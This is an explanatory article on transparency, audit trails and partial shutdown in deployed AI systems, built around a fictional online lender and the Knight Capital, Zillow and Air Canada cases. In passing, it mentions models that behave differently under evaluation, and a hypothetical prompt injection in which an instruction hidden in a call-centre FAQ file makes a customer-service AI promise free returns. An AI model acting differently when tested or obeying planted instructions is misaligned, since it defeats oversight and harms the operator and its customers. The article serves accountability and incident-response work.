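# Transparency, auditability and partial shutdown in deployed AI systems

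## What a deployed AI system consists of, and in what ways it is opaque

Transparency and auditability describe how far people can find out and check what an AI system did. Partial shutdown means switching off one faulty part of the system while the rest keeps working. These matter most when an organisation has built AI models into a larger software platform that its customers depend on. The platform's operators often cannot fully explain a model's outputs, and they cannot turn everything off each time something looks wrong.

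### An online lender and its six components

The example here is an invented online lender that receives 20,000 loan applications a day, approves 40% of them and earns 100 euros on each of the resulting 8,000 loans. Its platform has six main components: a document reader, a fraud filter, a credit-scoring model, a pricing model, a customer-service agent and the software that connects them. A component is any part of a platform that staff can change or stop separately, including smaller parts within these six, such as a data feed, a tool or a prompt (the written instructions that steer a language model).

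Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 6,000 euros over three years and uploads a payslip and a bank statement. The connecting software receives her form and passes the images to the document reader, a model that turns pictures of documents into data fields. It extracts her employer, her net monthly income of 2,400 euros and her rent of 800 euros. The fraud filter compares the documents and the form with patterns from earlier fraud cases and returns a low risk of fraud. The credit-scoring model, which the lender trained on the repayment records of past borrowers, takes her income, rent, debts and payment history and returns a 2% probability of default. That is below the lender's limit, so the connecting software approves the loan, and the pricing model calculates the interest rate from the probability, the amount and the term. She accepts. Two weeks later she writes that the lender has charged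 her arrangement fee twice. The customer-service agent looks up her account, finds both charges and refunds one.

The document reader, the fraud filter and the two models only return answers. The customer-service agent moves money, which makes it an agent, meaning an AI component that takes actions through tools or other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent that runs on a large language model into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness turns the model's output into actions, returns the results to the model, and can hold a step until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. Together they run in a loop of planning, acting and observing. For the double fee, the model proposes a look-up, the harness runs it and returns the two charges, the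 model proposes a refund, and the harness sends the refund to the payment system.

Loan applications and complaints also differ in who decides the order of the steps. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls a workflow explicit when a practitioner specifies which component processes which inputs, in what order and under what conditions, and implicit when the order emerges at run time from an agent's planning. An engineer can draw the route of every loan application before launch, but nobody can draw in advance the route the agent will take through its tools to answer the next complaint.

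A deployed system also includes people. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent around it, and the deployed system, which consists of agents and human operators in their organisation. The same division applies to a lender, whose deployed system includes the credit officers who review borderline cases and the manager who can order a stop.

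### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people responsible for a decision cannot tell how the system reached it. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, which later authors often follow, separates three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and complexity of learned models. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports her labels for these as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. In systems with many components, interaction between the parts is a fourth source.

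Secrecy means that a developer keeps a system's workings from outsiders. The lender's fraud filter comes from a supplier that does not reveal its rules, and the lender's staff see only a risk level. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, discusses a real case, COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in *State v. Loomis*, with written warnings, although the court could not verify the method. Rost's view is that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access, so forced disclosure would resolve its opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes that in some cases people may not want a remedy for secrecy. A fraud filter is an example, since publishing its rules would help fraudsters. The lender could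 still require the supplier by contract to let an auditor inspect the filter.

Opacity caused by lack of expertise depends on who is examining the system. A complaints officer at the lender may have full access to the scoring model's code but be unable to read it, while an engineer there can. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes from Burrell the general point that opacity depends on users as well as systems, so a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice. Reviewers may also lack time. If the lender retrains its scoring model every month and a thorough review takes six weeks, the version under review is always out of use by the time the review ends. Training, more staff and a slower release schedule all help.

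Scale and complexity can make a model opaque even to experts with full access to it. A scorecard with ten questions adds up points, and anyone can redo the sum. If the lender's model instead has 300 inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the values of the others, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of inputs that might interact, as well as larger groups. An expert can inspect every number in such a model and still not know why it refused an applicant. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) observes that even creators who have the source code, the trained parameters and the datasets may find it difficult or impossible to say how these combine into a decision.

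Sources disagree about how far explanation methods can reduce this opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* treats both lack of expertise and the gap between machine and human reasoning as problems that a built-in capacity for explanation can address, but *Liability regimes in the age of AI* warns that explanations of a black-box model may not be enough to demonstrate causation. Rost goes further for the most capable models, some of which behave differently under evaluation. In his account, full access to their weights and training logs does not solve that problem. He offers his ranking of opacity as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's reading of six governance arrangements. The ranking is relevant to the lender only if the language model inside its customer-service agent is one of the most capable models.

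Interaction can make a system opaque even when somebody understands every part. Suppose the 2% probability of default in the earlier example is the applicant's risk within twelve months, but the pricing model treats it as the risk over the whole three-year term of her loan. At a constant 2% a year, the risk over the term is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, so the interest rate covers roughly a third of the risk. Both models pass their own tests, because 2% is the correct twelve-month risk and the pricing model computes the right rate from the number it receives. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, call this joint inconsistency, in which individually valid outputs contradict each other once combined and no test of a single component can detect the defect.

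They also describe propagation, in which an error gains authority from each agent that relays it. Something similar can happen at the lender. The document reader misreads an income of 2,400 euros as 240, the scoring model rates the applicant as high risk, the connecting software issues a refusal, and the customer-service agent then tells her as fact that her income is too low.

An engineer can find a mismatch between conventional components by comparing their specifications. Agents may have no such specifications to compare because, as Richard and colleagues point out, the interface between them is an output that one agent generates at run time and the next interprets. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe, even when a single organisation controls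 them all. One failure they list is that agents running on similar models can fail on the same inputs. The lender would face a version of this if its document reader and its agent used the same language model.

Testing the whole assembly has limits, because a test cannot distinguish an effect from noise when the effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were this small. The lender has only one agent, so most of its interactions can still be inspected, but this becomes less true with each agent it adds.

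### Five terms for what people can see and do

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system to people outside the team that runs it. A lender is transparent when it tells applicants that a model scores them, which kinds of data the model uses and where to complain. It can disclose all of this and still be unable to say why it refused a particular person. To do that, it needs an explanation, which is an account of the inputs or steps that led to a specific output. "Your existing debts take up 45% of your income, and this lowered your score the most" is an explanation if the model did in fact score the applicant that way.

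A system is auditable if someone who did not build it can reconstruct and check what it did, using evidence that nobody can alter unnoticed. The main evidence is the audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, versions, outputs, actions and human approvals. For example, an outside auditor reviewing a credit refusal from last March can use the trail to establish which version of the scoring model ran, what income the document reader had extracted and whether a credit officer looked at the case. The auditor does not need to understand the model's weights to do this.

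Observability is how far staff can follow a system's behaviour and data flow while it runs. For example, a screen might show the hourly share of payslips on which the document reader finds no income. Controllability is how far staff can limit the effects of a component while the system runs. The lender has some controllability if it can stop the agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions.

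The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines observability more widely, to include the basis of the AI's decisions as well as its internal state and data flow. Keeping explanation separate from observability is useful in practice, because a lender can have plenty of observability and very few explanations. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this distinction for agents, noting that a trace may show that an agent called a tool or sent a message but leave unclear which policies, memories or readings of the context made the action seem appropriate. The lender's log shows a refund of 300 euros at 14:02, but not whether the agent misread the fee table or followed an instruction that a customer had hidden in a message. According to the same paper, research on the internal computations of models may close part of this gap.

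### "Rogue" implies no intention

A rogue component is one that acts outside its intended task or rules, whether because of a defect, bad data, an attack or its own behaviour. Calling a component rogue does not imply a motive. Reid and colleagues apply a similar caution to all their terms. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

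At the lender, a document reader that misreads payslips is rogue in this sense, and so is an agent that refunds fees the lender never charged. Such a broad term is useful because staff usually have to act before they know the cause. The recurring example will be a mundane fault in which the document reader begins to misread a further 2% of applications, or 400 a day, on top of its ordinary errors.

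### Observability and controllability in combination

The Japan AI Safety Institute links its two main terms to the established stages of incident response, observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment and recovery. The approach book then combines the two terms in four ways, which the document reader's fault can illustrate.

| Combination | The institute's name for it | The lender when its document reader fails |
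|---|---|---|
| Observable and controllable | Ideal | Staff see that the extra errors come from the reader and switch to its previous version. Lending continues. |
| Observable, not controllable | Limited control | Staff see the errors, but the reader runs at a supplier and they have no means to switch it off or replace it. |
| Controllable, not observable | Limited observation | Every component has a switch. Staff see strange refusals and cannot tell which switch to use. |
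| Neither | Unmanaged | The lender learns of the errors from angry customers and has no way to limit them. |

A lender that has paid for switches but has limited observation will still tend to stop too much. If the staff do not know which component is at fault, they can be sure of stopping it only by stopping everything. That forgoes up to 800,000 euros of earnings a day (8,000 loans at 100 euros each) because of an error in 400 of 20,000 daily applications. The staff could instead switch off one component each day and watch whether refusals return to normal. If the fault is equally likely to lie in any of the six components, it runs for two and a half days on average before they reach the right one, and affects another 1,000 applications. This approach also assumes that something else can do each component's work while it is off, and that the fault lies in one component rather than between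 two. A manager under pressure therefore has good reason to choose the full stop. The summary edition from the Japan AI Safety Institute names "overly broad shutdowns" as the typical result of limited observation.

The approach book adds a reason based on how AI systems are structured. Conventional incident response isolates a server, a network segment or an account, which works because the system's components stay fairly fixed. In an AI system, models, data and outside services depend on one another more closely and their behaviour changes during operation, so it is hard to say what to isolate. Staff can then easily stop too little or too much.

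In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in the FAQ file of a company's call centre, and the customer-service AI starts telling callers that all returns are free. Return requests flood the warehouse. The model's developer reports that the model is working normally, and the firm that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its training logs. Both may well be right, because the fault is in a document that belongs to neither. The company cannot find the cause and suspends all its use of AI, although isolating that one file would have been enough.

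The approach book is conceptual and contains no count of how often organisations shut down more than they need to, so the size of the problem is unknown. Its grid is also simpler than practice, where both properties vary by degree and from one component to the next. The lender may have a good view of its document reader but no separate switch for it. It may also be able to cut off the agent's refunds in a second without knowing why the agent issued them. It is therefore better for the lender to place each of its six components in the grid than to give the whole platform a single grade.

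## Estimating what an undetected fault costs

Monitoring, records and switches cost money, so an organisation needs some idea of what a fault would cost without them. A basic estimate is:

loss = harm per day × (time to detect + time to stop) + repair, fines and lost custom

Time to detect is the period from the start of a fault to its discovery, and time to stop is the period from its discovery to the end of its effects. Repair covers correcting past decisions and compensating the people they affected. Lost custom is the profit the organisation would have earned from customers who leave or never apply.

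### The document reader's fault in euros

The lender's faulty document reader misreads a further 400 applications a day at an average cost of 150 euros each, so the fault costs 60,000 euros a day. If the effects last 21 days, the total is 1.26 million euros. If staff find the fault after two days and take one hour to restore the previous version, the total is 60,000 × (2 + 1/24) = 122,500 euros, about 90% less.

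The average cost of 150 euros per misreading is harder to work out than the total. Suppose the misreadings lead the lender each day to refuse 120 good applicants, who would each have earned it 100 euros, and to approve 24 people who cannot afford their loans, at an average loss of 2,000 euros each. The refusals cost 12,000 euros and the bad loans 48,000. The other 256 misreadings change no decision. An estimate that counted only lost earnings would miss four-fifths of the lender's losses. Losses from bad loans also take time to appear, because a borrower may pay for several months before defaulting. The total also leaves out harm that falls only on applicants. A woman whom the lender wrongly refuses may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs the lender nothing unless she complains or a regulator steps in.

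With this fault, each extra day before detection costs 60,000 euros, and each extra hour taken to stop it costs 2,500. The lender therefore saves far more by noticing the fault a day earlier than by cutting the time to stop it from an hour to a minute. The speed of the stop matters much more for a component that can do its damage in minutes, such as an agent that pays refunds.

Repair costs also grow with time and depend heavily on records. The lender receives 420,000 applications in 21 days. If each re-check costs 5 euros and nobody can tell which applications the fault affected, re-checking them all costs 2.1 million euros, more than the direct harm. If the audit trail lets staff narrow the search to 10,000 applications, the re-check costs 50,000 euros, about 2 million euros less. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may fail to grasp the scope of an incident when they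 cannot observe how their AI reaches decisions.

To turn the estimate into a budget, the lender needs to know how often such faults occur. If one occurs every two years, finding and stopping it in two days and an hour instead of 21 days saves about 569,000 euros a year in direct harm. The lender should not pay more than that a year for faster detection and stopping, unless savings on repair or fines justify it. The frequency is a guess, because an incident log contains only the faults that somebody found. The AI Safety Institute cites a benchmark from the research firm Forrester of 10–15% of cybersecurity budgets for incident response. This is a poor substitute for the calculation because it is based on what companies spend, not on what their faults cost.

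### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker-dealer that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), attributes the fault to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

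The fault was in a router, software that splits a customer's order into smaller orders and sends them to the market. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg. Power Peg had once used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code, which reused the setting that used to switch Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

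On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after customers' purchases and sales were complete. Another part of Knight's system had detected that they were complete but did not pass this information to the router. The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each order.

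It is hard to say when Knight detected the fault. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Most of the 45 minutes was therefore time to stop the fault rather than time to detect it, although staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

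Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million, though the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could later close its positions. Knight paid a $12 million fine, under 3% of the trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight also ran short of regulatory capital and had to pay for an independent review of its controls.

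Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not broadly check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The loss ten months later was about 60 times as large. The cost of a past incident poorly predicts the cost of the next one when nothing limits how much money a component can commit. The lender should therefore also estimate a worst case for its customer-service agent by multiplying the largest refund the agent can issue by the number of refunds it could issue before somebody stops it.

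### Zillow's overpriced homes

Zillow, a US company that runs property websites, began buying, repairing and reselling homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It used algorithms to estimate what each home was worth and how that value would change before resale. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its workforce.

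A mistake in a home's price becomes certain only when the home sells. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead. According to Michigan Public (2021), the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it added more than 6,600 homes to its stock before it knew what they would sell for. Spread over the 92 days of the quarter, the write-down averages about $3.3 million a day.

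Stopping was also slow. Zillow announced a pause in the business two weeks before it decided to close it, yet most of the further losses were on homes it still expected to buy in the fourth quarter, because it had to complete the contracts it had signed. The lender has a similar problem, since the bad loans it approved during the fault stay on its books after staff repair the reader.

Zillow and its investors disagree about what went wrong. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed forecasting, saying that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout*, 2021). Investors who sued the company allege that managers deliberately paid more than the algorithm recommended.

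The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised the investors' complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). They say that early in 2021 Zillow launched a programme in some markets that made initial offers without a human pricing expert. It then missed its targets for buying homes and began Project Ketchup, in which, they say, it applied "overlays" that raised offers well above the prices its algorithm and analysts had indicated. They put the average increase at 4–8% between about June and August 2021, and base part of their case on statements by former employees. The judge let most of the claims proceed, but his decision does not confirm the factual allegations, because a US court must treat them as true at that stage.

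By a rough calculation, the alleged overlays could account for anywhere from half to nearly all of the write-down. Zillow Offers sold 3,032 homes in the quarter for $1,173 million, or about $387,000 each, so an overlay of 4–8% would be $15,500–31,000 per home. The write-down comes to about $31,400 for each of the 9,680 homes that Zillow bought. This does not prove that the overlays caused the write-down. The calculation uses selling prices in place of purchase prices, and it spreads the write-down over some homes that Zillow may already have resold. The investors also say that Zillow had been underestimating the rise in house prices, in which case part of the overlay may have corrected a real error.

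Zillow's legal costs are not yet final. Zillow (2026) petitioned the US Supreme Court after an appeals court refused a rehearing in January 2026. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027, almost six years after the business closed.

### One passenger's claim against Air Canada

Wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot to a passenger, Jake Moffatt, cost the airline very little, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's website where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

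Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and spent nearly three months writing to the airline. On 8 February 2023, three days after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the reply, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The admission came 89 days after the advice. The fault lasted at least that long, but the tribunal did not establish when the chatbot began giving this answer or when the airline corrected it.

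Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything there. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees. The airline supplied no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure of C$380 per flight given by the customer, Moffatt. A company that does not produce its records may have to pay damages based on the customer's figures.

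The award shows what one mistake cost, but estimating the total also requires the number of people who relied on the answer, which nobody has published. If the chatbot had misled ten passengers a day for 89 days, damages at the same rate would have been about C$579,000. Most people would not spend more than a year pursuing a C$650 claim, so a company's legal bill can be far lower than the harm it caused.

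Who pays can also depend on what the customer should have realised. The AI Safety Institute describes a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, under which customers may not rely on an automated action that the company did not reasonably expect if they knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Such a rule might prevent a borrower from holding a lender to a loan that its pricing model offered at 0.01% interest. It probably would not apply to Moffatt, because the tribunal found no reason why a passenger should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

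### Whether opacity caused the losses

| Case | What people could not see | For how long | Known bill | Part played by an opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Which system was sending the orders | 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of unread warnings | Over $460 million, plus a $12 million penalty | None: programmers had written the rules |
| Zillow | What the homes would sell for | About five months, if the overlays began in June | $544–569 million in write-downs and expected losses, with the lawsuit open | In dispute |
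| Air Canada | That the chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy | At least 89 days | C$812.02 for one passenger | Unknown: the airline did not describe the chatbot |

None of these cases establishes that a model nobody could explain caused the loss. A programmer at Knight could have read every line of the code, but the company lacked oversight of the system. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. At Air Canada, somebody could have compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page without knowing how the chatbot worked. If the investors are right about Zillow, its managers knew why the offers were high, because they had raised them.

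A lack of oversight raises the estimate mostly by lengthening the time it takes to detect a fault, because nobody compares a component's output with what it should be. A model's opacity mostly makes finding the cause and correcting the component slower and more expensive. The lender's document reader is a learned model that no one can fully explain, but a clerk holding the payslip can see at once that it has read 2,400 euros as 240.

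Faults in the credit-scoring model are harder to detect because no clerk can look up whether a 2% probability of default is right, and the repayments that would settle it arrive over months or years. Until then, staff can only judge whether the model's reasons make sense, which is difficult if the model is opaque. Zillow's pricing had the same delay between a decision and its result. Opacity therefore probably does the most harm when the right answer comes late, because staff cannot yet find faults by simply comparing the model's output with it.

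The AI Safety Institute gives opacity a larger role. It argues that AI systems behave probabilistically and that staff often cannot reproduce an anomaly, which makes its root cause hard to find. This is plausible, but the institute provides no measured losses to support it. The three cases cannot refute it either, because they became public through an enormous loss or one customer's persistence. A fault in an opaque model that nobody noticed would not have led to a court ruling.

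This is a reason for the lender to start with the inexpensive comparisons. A count of orders in and out, connected to an automatic halt, would probably have helped Knight, but explanation methods would not have.

### Loss of reputation

Lost business is the least certain item in the estimate and may be the largest. Suppose news of the document reader's fault reduces the lender's business by 1% for a year. The lender earns 800,000 euros a day, so it would lose 8,000 euros a day, or 2.9 million over the year, which is more than twice the direct harm of the 21-day fault. A fall of 0.1% would cost only 292,000 euros, and the lender has little basis for choosing between the two figures in advance.

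Share prices react within hours, but very little of the fall in Zillow's can be counted as damage to its reputation. ZDNet reports that the shares fell 11% during trading on the day of the announcement and another 8% after hours, which compounds to about 18%. Zillow published its quarterly results the same day, along with the write-down, the job cuts and the end of a business that investors had expected to grow. Inman notes that a report the day before had said the company hoped to sell about 7,000 houses. Investors were revising their view of Zillow's profits for several reasons at once, most of which had nothing to do with whether customers still trusted it.

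An analyst can remove some of the noise in a share price by comparing the company with similar ones. Suppose a company worth 1 billion euros loses 5% of its value on the day it discloses a fault, while similar companies lose 1%. The difference of 4 percentage points is worth 40 million euros. If the company expects to pay 15 million for repairs and fines, the remaining 25 million is an upper limit on the market's estimate of reputational loss, and it still includes the effect of anything else the company announced that day. The method works only for listed companies, and the effect of a fault that cost this company 1.26 million euros would be too small to distinguish from the share's ordinary daily movement.

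Customers' behaviour gives a more direct measure. The lender could compare people whose applications it misread with similar people whose applications it read correctly, and count how many in each group apply again within a year. If 10% of the misread group and 15% of the other group apply again, the lender has lost 5 repeat applications for every 100 people affected. This method misses the reaction of people who only heard about the fault, and the lender has to wait a year for the result.

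Companies' risk disclosures to investors are weaker evidence. In its November 2021 announcement, Zillow listed dozens of factors that could affect its results, including disruption to its relationships with customers, but gave no amount or probability for any of them. Such a list shows that a company's lawyers have thought of a risk. It can also fail to protect the company. The judge in the Zillow case found it plausible that generic warnings were insufficient, because the investors alleged that the risks had already materialised. Managers who know of a fault but keep describing it to investors as only a possibility may therefore add the cost of a lawsuit to the cost of the fault.

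Insurance can reduce the lender's loss, but the lender should subtract only what its own policies would pay, after checking whether they exclude losses caused by AI. Premiums and exclusions are a poor guide to reputational loss, because liability insurance covers claims against a company, not the loss of customers who leave without making a claim.

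## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

An audit trail can save the lender most of the work of re-checking past applications, but only if the platform records it while making decisions. Nobody can later recover an input or version number that the platform did not store.

### Four tests of an audit trail

Suppose the lender refused a woman's loan application on 12 March 2026 because the document reader misread her monthly income of 2,400 euros as 240. She complains on 20 September. The lender can judge its audit trail by how well its staff can reconstruct the decision.

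| Test | What staff try to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Set out what each component received and returned, in order | Inputs, outputs and times under one application number |
| Rerun | Give the same inputs to the same version and compare the results | Stored inputs, settings and an archived copy of the version |
| Attribution | Name the version that ran and the people who approved it or reviewed the case | Version numbers and records of approvals |
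| Integrity | Show an outsider that nobody has changed the records since March | Digital fingerprints of the records, some of them held outside the company |

An audit trail can show what a system decided without letting staff reproduce the decision. If a lender retrains its scoring model every month and keeps only the current version, staff can still look up what the March version returned, but they cannot rerun it.

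Attribution often fails because the evidence is kept in too many places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which version was running, which prompt and settings it used, who approved it and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, according to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mails.

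Their remedy is to record human decisions in the same log as technical events. These decisions include approvals of a version or data set, waivers that permit an exception to a normal control, and attestations, which are formal statements, for example that the company holds a licence for its training data. Each entry names the person responsible, the reason, the versions it covers and any conditions. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when they need to name the reviewer and show that person's authority to decide and what event triggers a review.

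Combining the two types of entry also reveals missing steps. For high-risk systems, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule that every deployment in the log must have an earlier approval. At Knight Capital, a deployment entry for each server would have shown that the new code was on only seven of the eight servers.

### What to record for each type of system

The fields to record depend on what the component does. A predictive model turns a fixed set of inputs into a number. A language model with document retrieval first searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to its prompt, and an agent also takes actions.

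| System | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Predictive model | Application number and time; model version, training data set and training run; each input value and the component that supplied it; output; the limit applied and the resulting decision; any change a person made |
| Language model with document retrieval | Request number and time; exact model version; full prompt; settings, including any random seed; search query; text and version of each passage found; any safety filter that intervened; answer |
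| Agent | The language-model fields for every step; the identity it acted under and the person it acted for; its permissions at the time; each tool call with its arguments and result; refused actions; human approvals and what the approver saw |

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide lists uses for such fields in predictive models. A log of individual predictions helps staff find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour and notice drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or in how they relate to the correct answer. Identifiers for data sets and training runs let staff trace a model version back to its training data.

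When a system retrieves documents, storing the retrieved passage is safer than storing a link to it, because someone may edit the page before anyone investigates. A dated log of answers would also have shown when Air Canada's chatbot began giving its wrong advice.

The record should include the agent's permissions at the time of each action, because permissions change. If the lender lowers the agent's refund limit from 500 to 200 euros in May, staff who check only the current limit will wrongly conclude that a 300-euro refund in April broke the rules. The record should also include refused actions, because they cause no loss and so draw no complaints that would alert staff. Fifty blocked attempts to refund 5,000 euros are a clear warning, but staff will see it only if the agent's harness logs what it blocks.

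The record of an approval needs to show when it was given and what was approved, as well as who approved it. A manager who approves 200 refunds in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each and probably read none of them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is inadequate for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercises.

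Some indirect evidence suggests that developers log little of this. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, all of which used software libraries for purposes such as privacy, fairness or explanation. They classified a sample of 340 logging statements. Of these, 73.2% recorded no metric and mostly held debugging messages or general information, 14.1% recorded training settings, and 5.0% recorded performance measures such as accuracy.

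Foalem and colleagues propose a logging framework that adds measures of fairness, privacy and explanation. They based it largely on the functions that the 85 projects already used, and asked developers for their views on it. Only 22 people replied to 2,735 e-mails, and most of them were researchers, so the survey provides weak support for the framework. The framework also serves a different purpose from reconstructing a decision. A fairness score summarises thousands of decisions and cannot show why the lender refused one woman in March, but complete decision records would let an analyst calculate many such scores later.

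### A completed record

For the March refusal, the scoring model's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application and time | A-58213, 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Component | Credit-scoring model, version 4.2 |
| Training | Borrower data set of February 2026, training run 118 |
| Inputs | Net monthly income 240 euros, from document reader 3.1; rent 800 euros, from document reader 3.1; 298 further values |
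| Source document | Payslip image, held in a separate store under number P-90417 |
| Output | 31% probability of default |
| Decision | Refusal, because the limit is 5% |
| Approval of this version | M. Keller, head of credit risk, 27 February 2026 |
| Human review of this case | None |
| Fingerprint of the previous record | 77c0… |
| Fingerprint of this record | e09b… |

With this entry, a complaints officer can see within minutes that the model received an income of 240 euros but the payslip shows 2,400. If the lender had not kept the payslip image, the record would look like a correct refusal of someone who could not pay her rent.

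Staff can reconstruct her case only if the application number appears in the entries of all six components. Ojewale and colleagues organise their log by model, data set and deployment. This helps staff find out which version was live, but the lender would have to add the application number to the format's free-form details.

Their proposal is also at an early stage. They wrote a small open-source Python library that records training, deployment and requests to a model, along with a command-line tool for approvals and a short sample log. They call the extra work modest but do not measure it, and they leave the question of how auditors and regulators would use such a trail to future research. For each request, the library stores fingerprints of the input and output and, optionally, a short preview. This protects customers' data, but a fingerprint can only be used to check a copy that somebody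 has kept, not to recover a lost payslip.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the record before it:

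hₙ = SHA-256(record n, hₙ₋₁)

1. The logging software begins with a fixed value, h₀.
2. It joins record 1 to h₀, computes h₁ and stores h₁ with record 1.
3. It joins record 2 to h₁ to compute h₂, and continues in the same way for every new record.
4. An auditor who wants to check the log repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares each result with the stored hash.

Suppose record 2 contains the income of 240 euros, and an employee changes it to 2,400 to hide the misreading. The hash the auditor computes for record 2 no longer matches h₂. If the employee also replaces h₂, the check fails at record 3, because the software computed h₃ from the old h₂. To avoid detection, the employee has to replace every later hash too.

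Someone who can write to the whole log can alter a record and recompute every later hash, and the forged chain will pass the check. Six months of the lender's records amount to about 22 million hashes, which an ordinary server can recompute within an hour. A simple defence is to regularly lodge the newest hash with someone outside the company. If the lender sends it to its auditor every evening, a rewritten log will not produce the hash the auditor holds. An employee can then escape detection only by altering records written since the last hash was sent.

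An auditor can also use the lodged hash to detect missing records at the end of a log. If someone deletes the last hundred records, every hash in the shorter chain is still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail, but it can rule out deletions at the end only if the auditor has a hash or a record count from another source. They recommend digital signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, but their library has only the chain.

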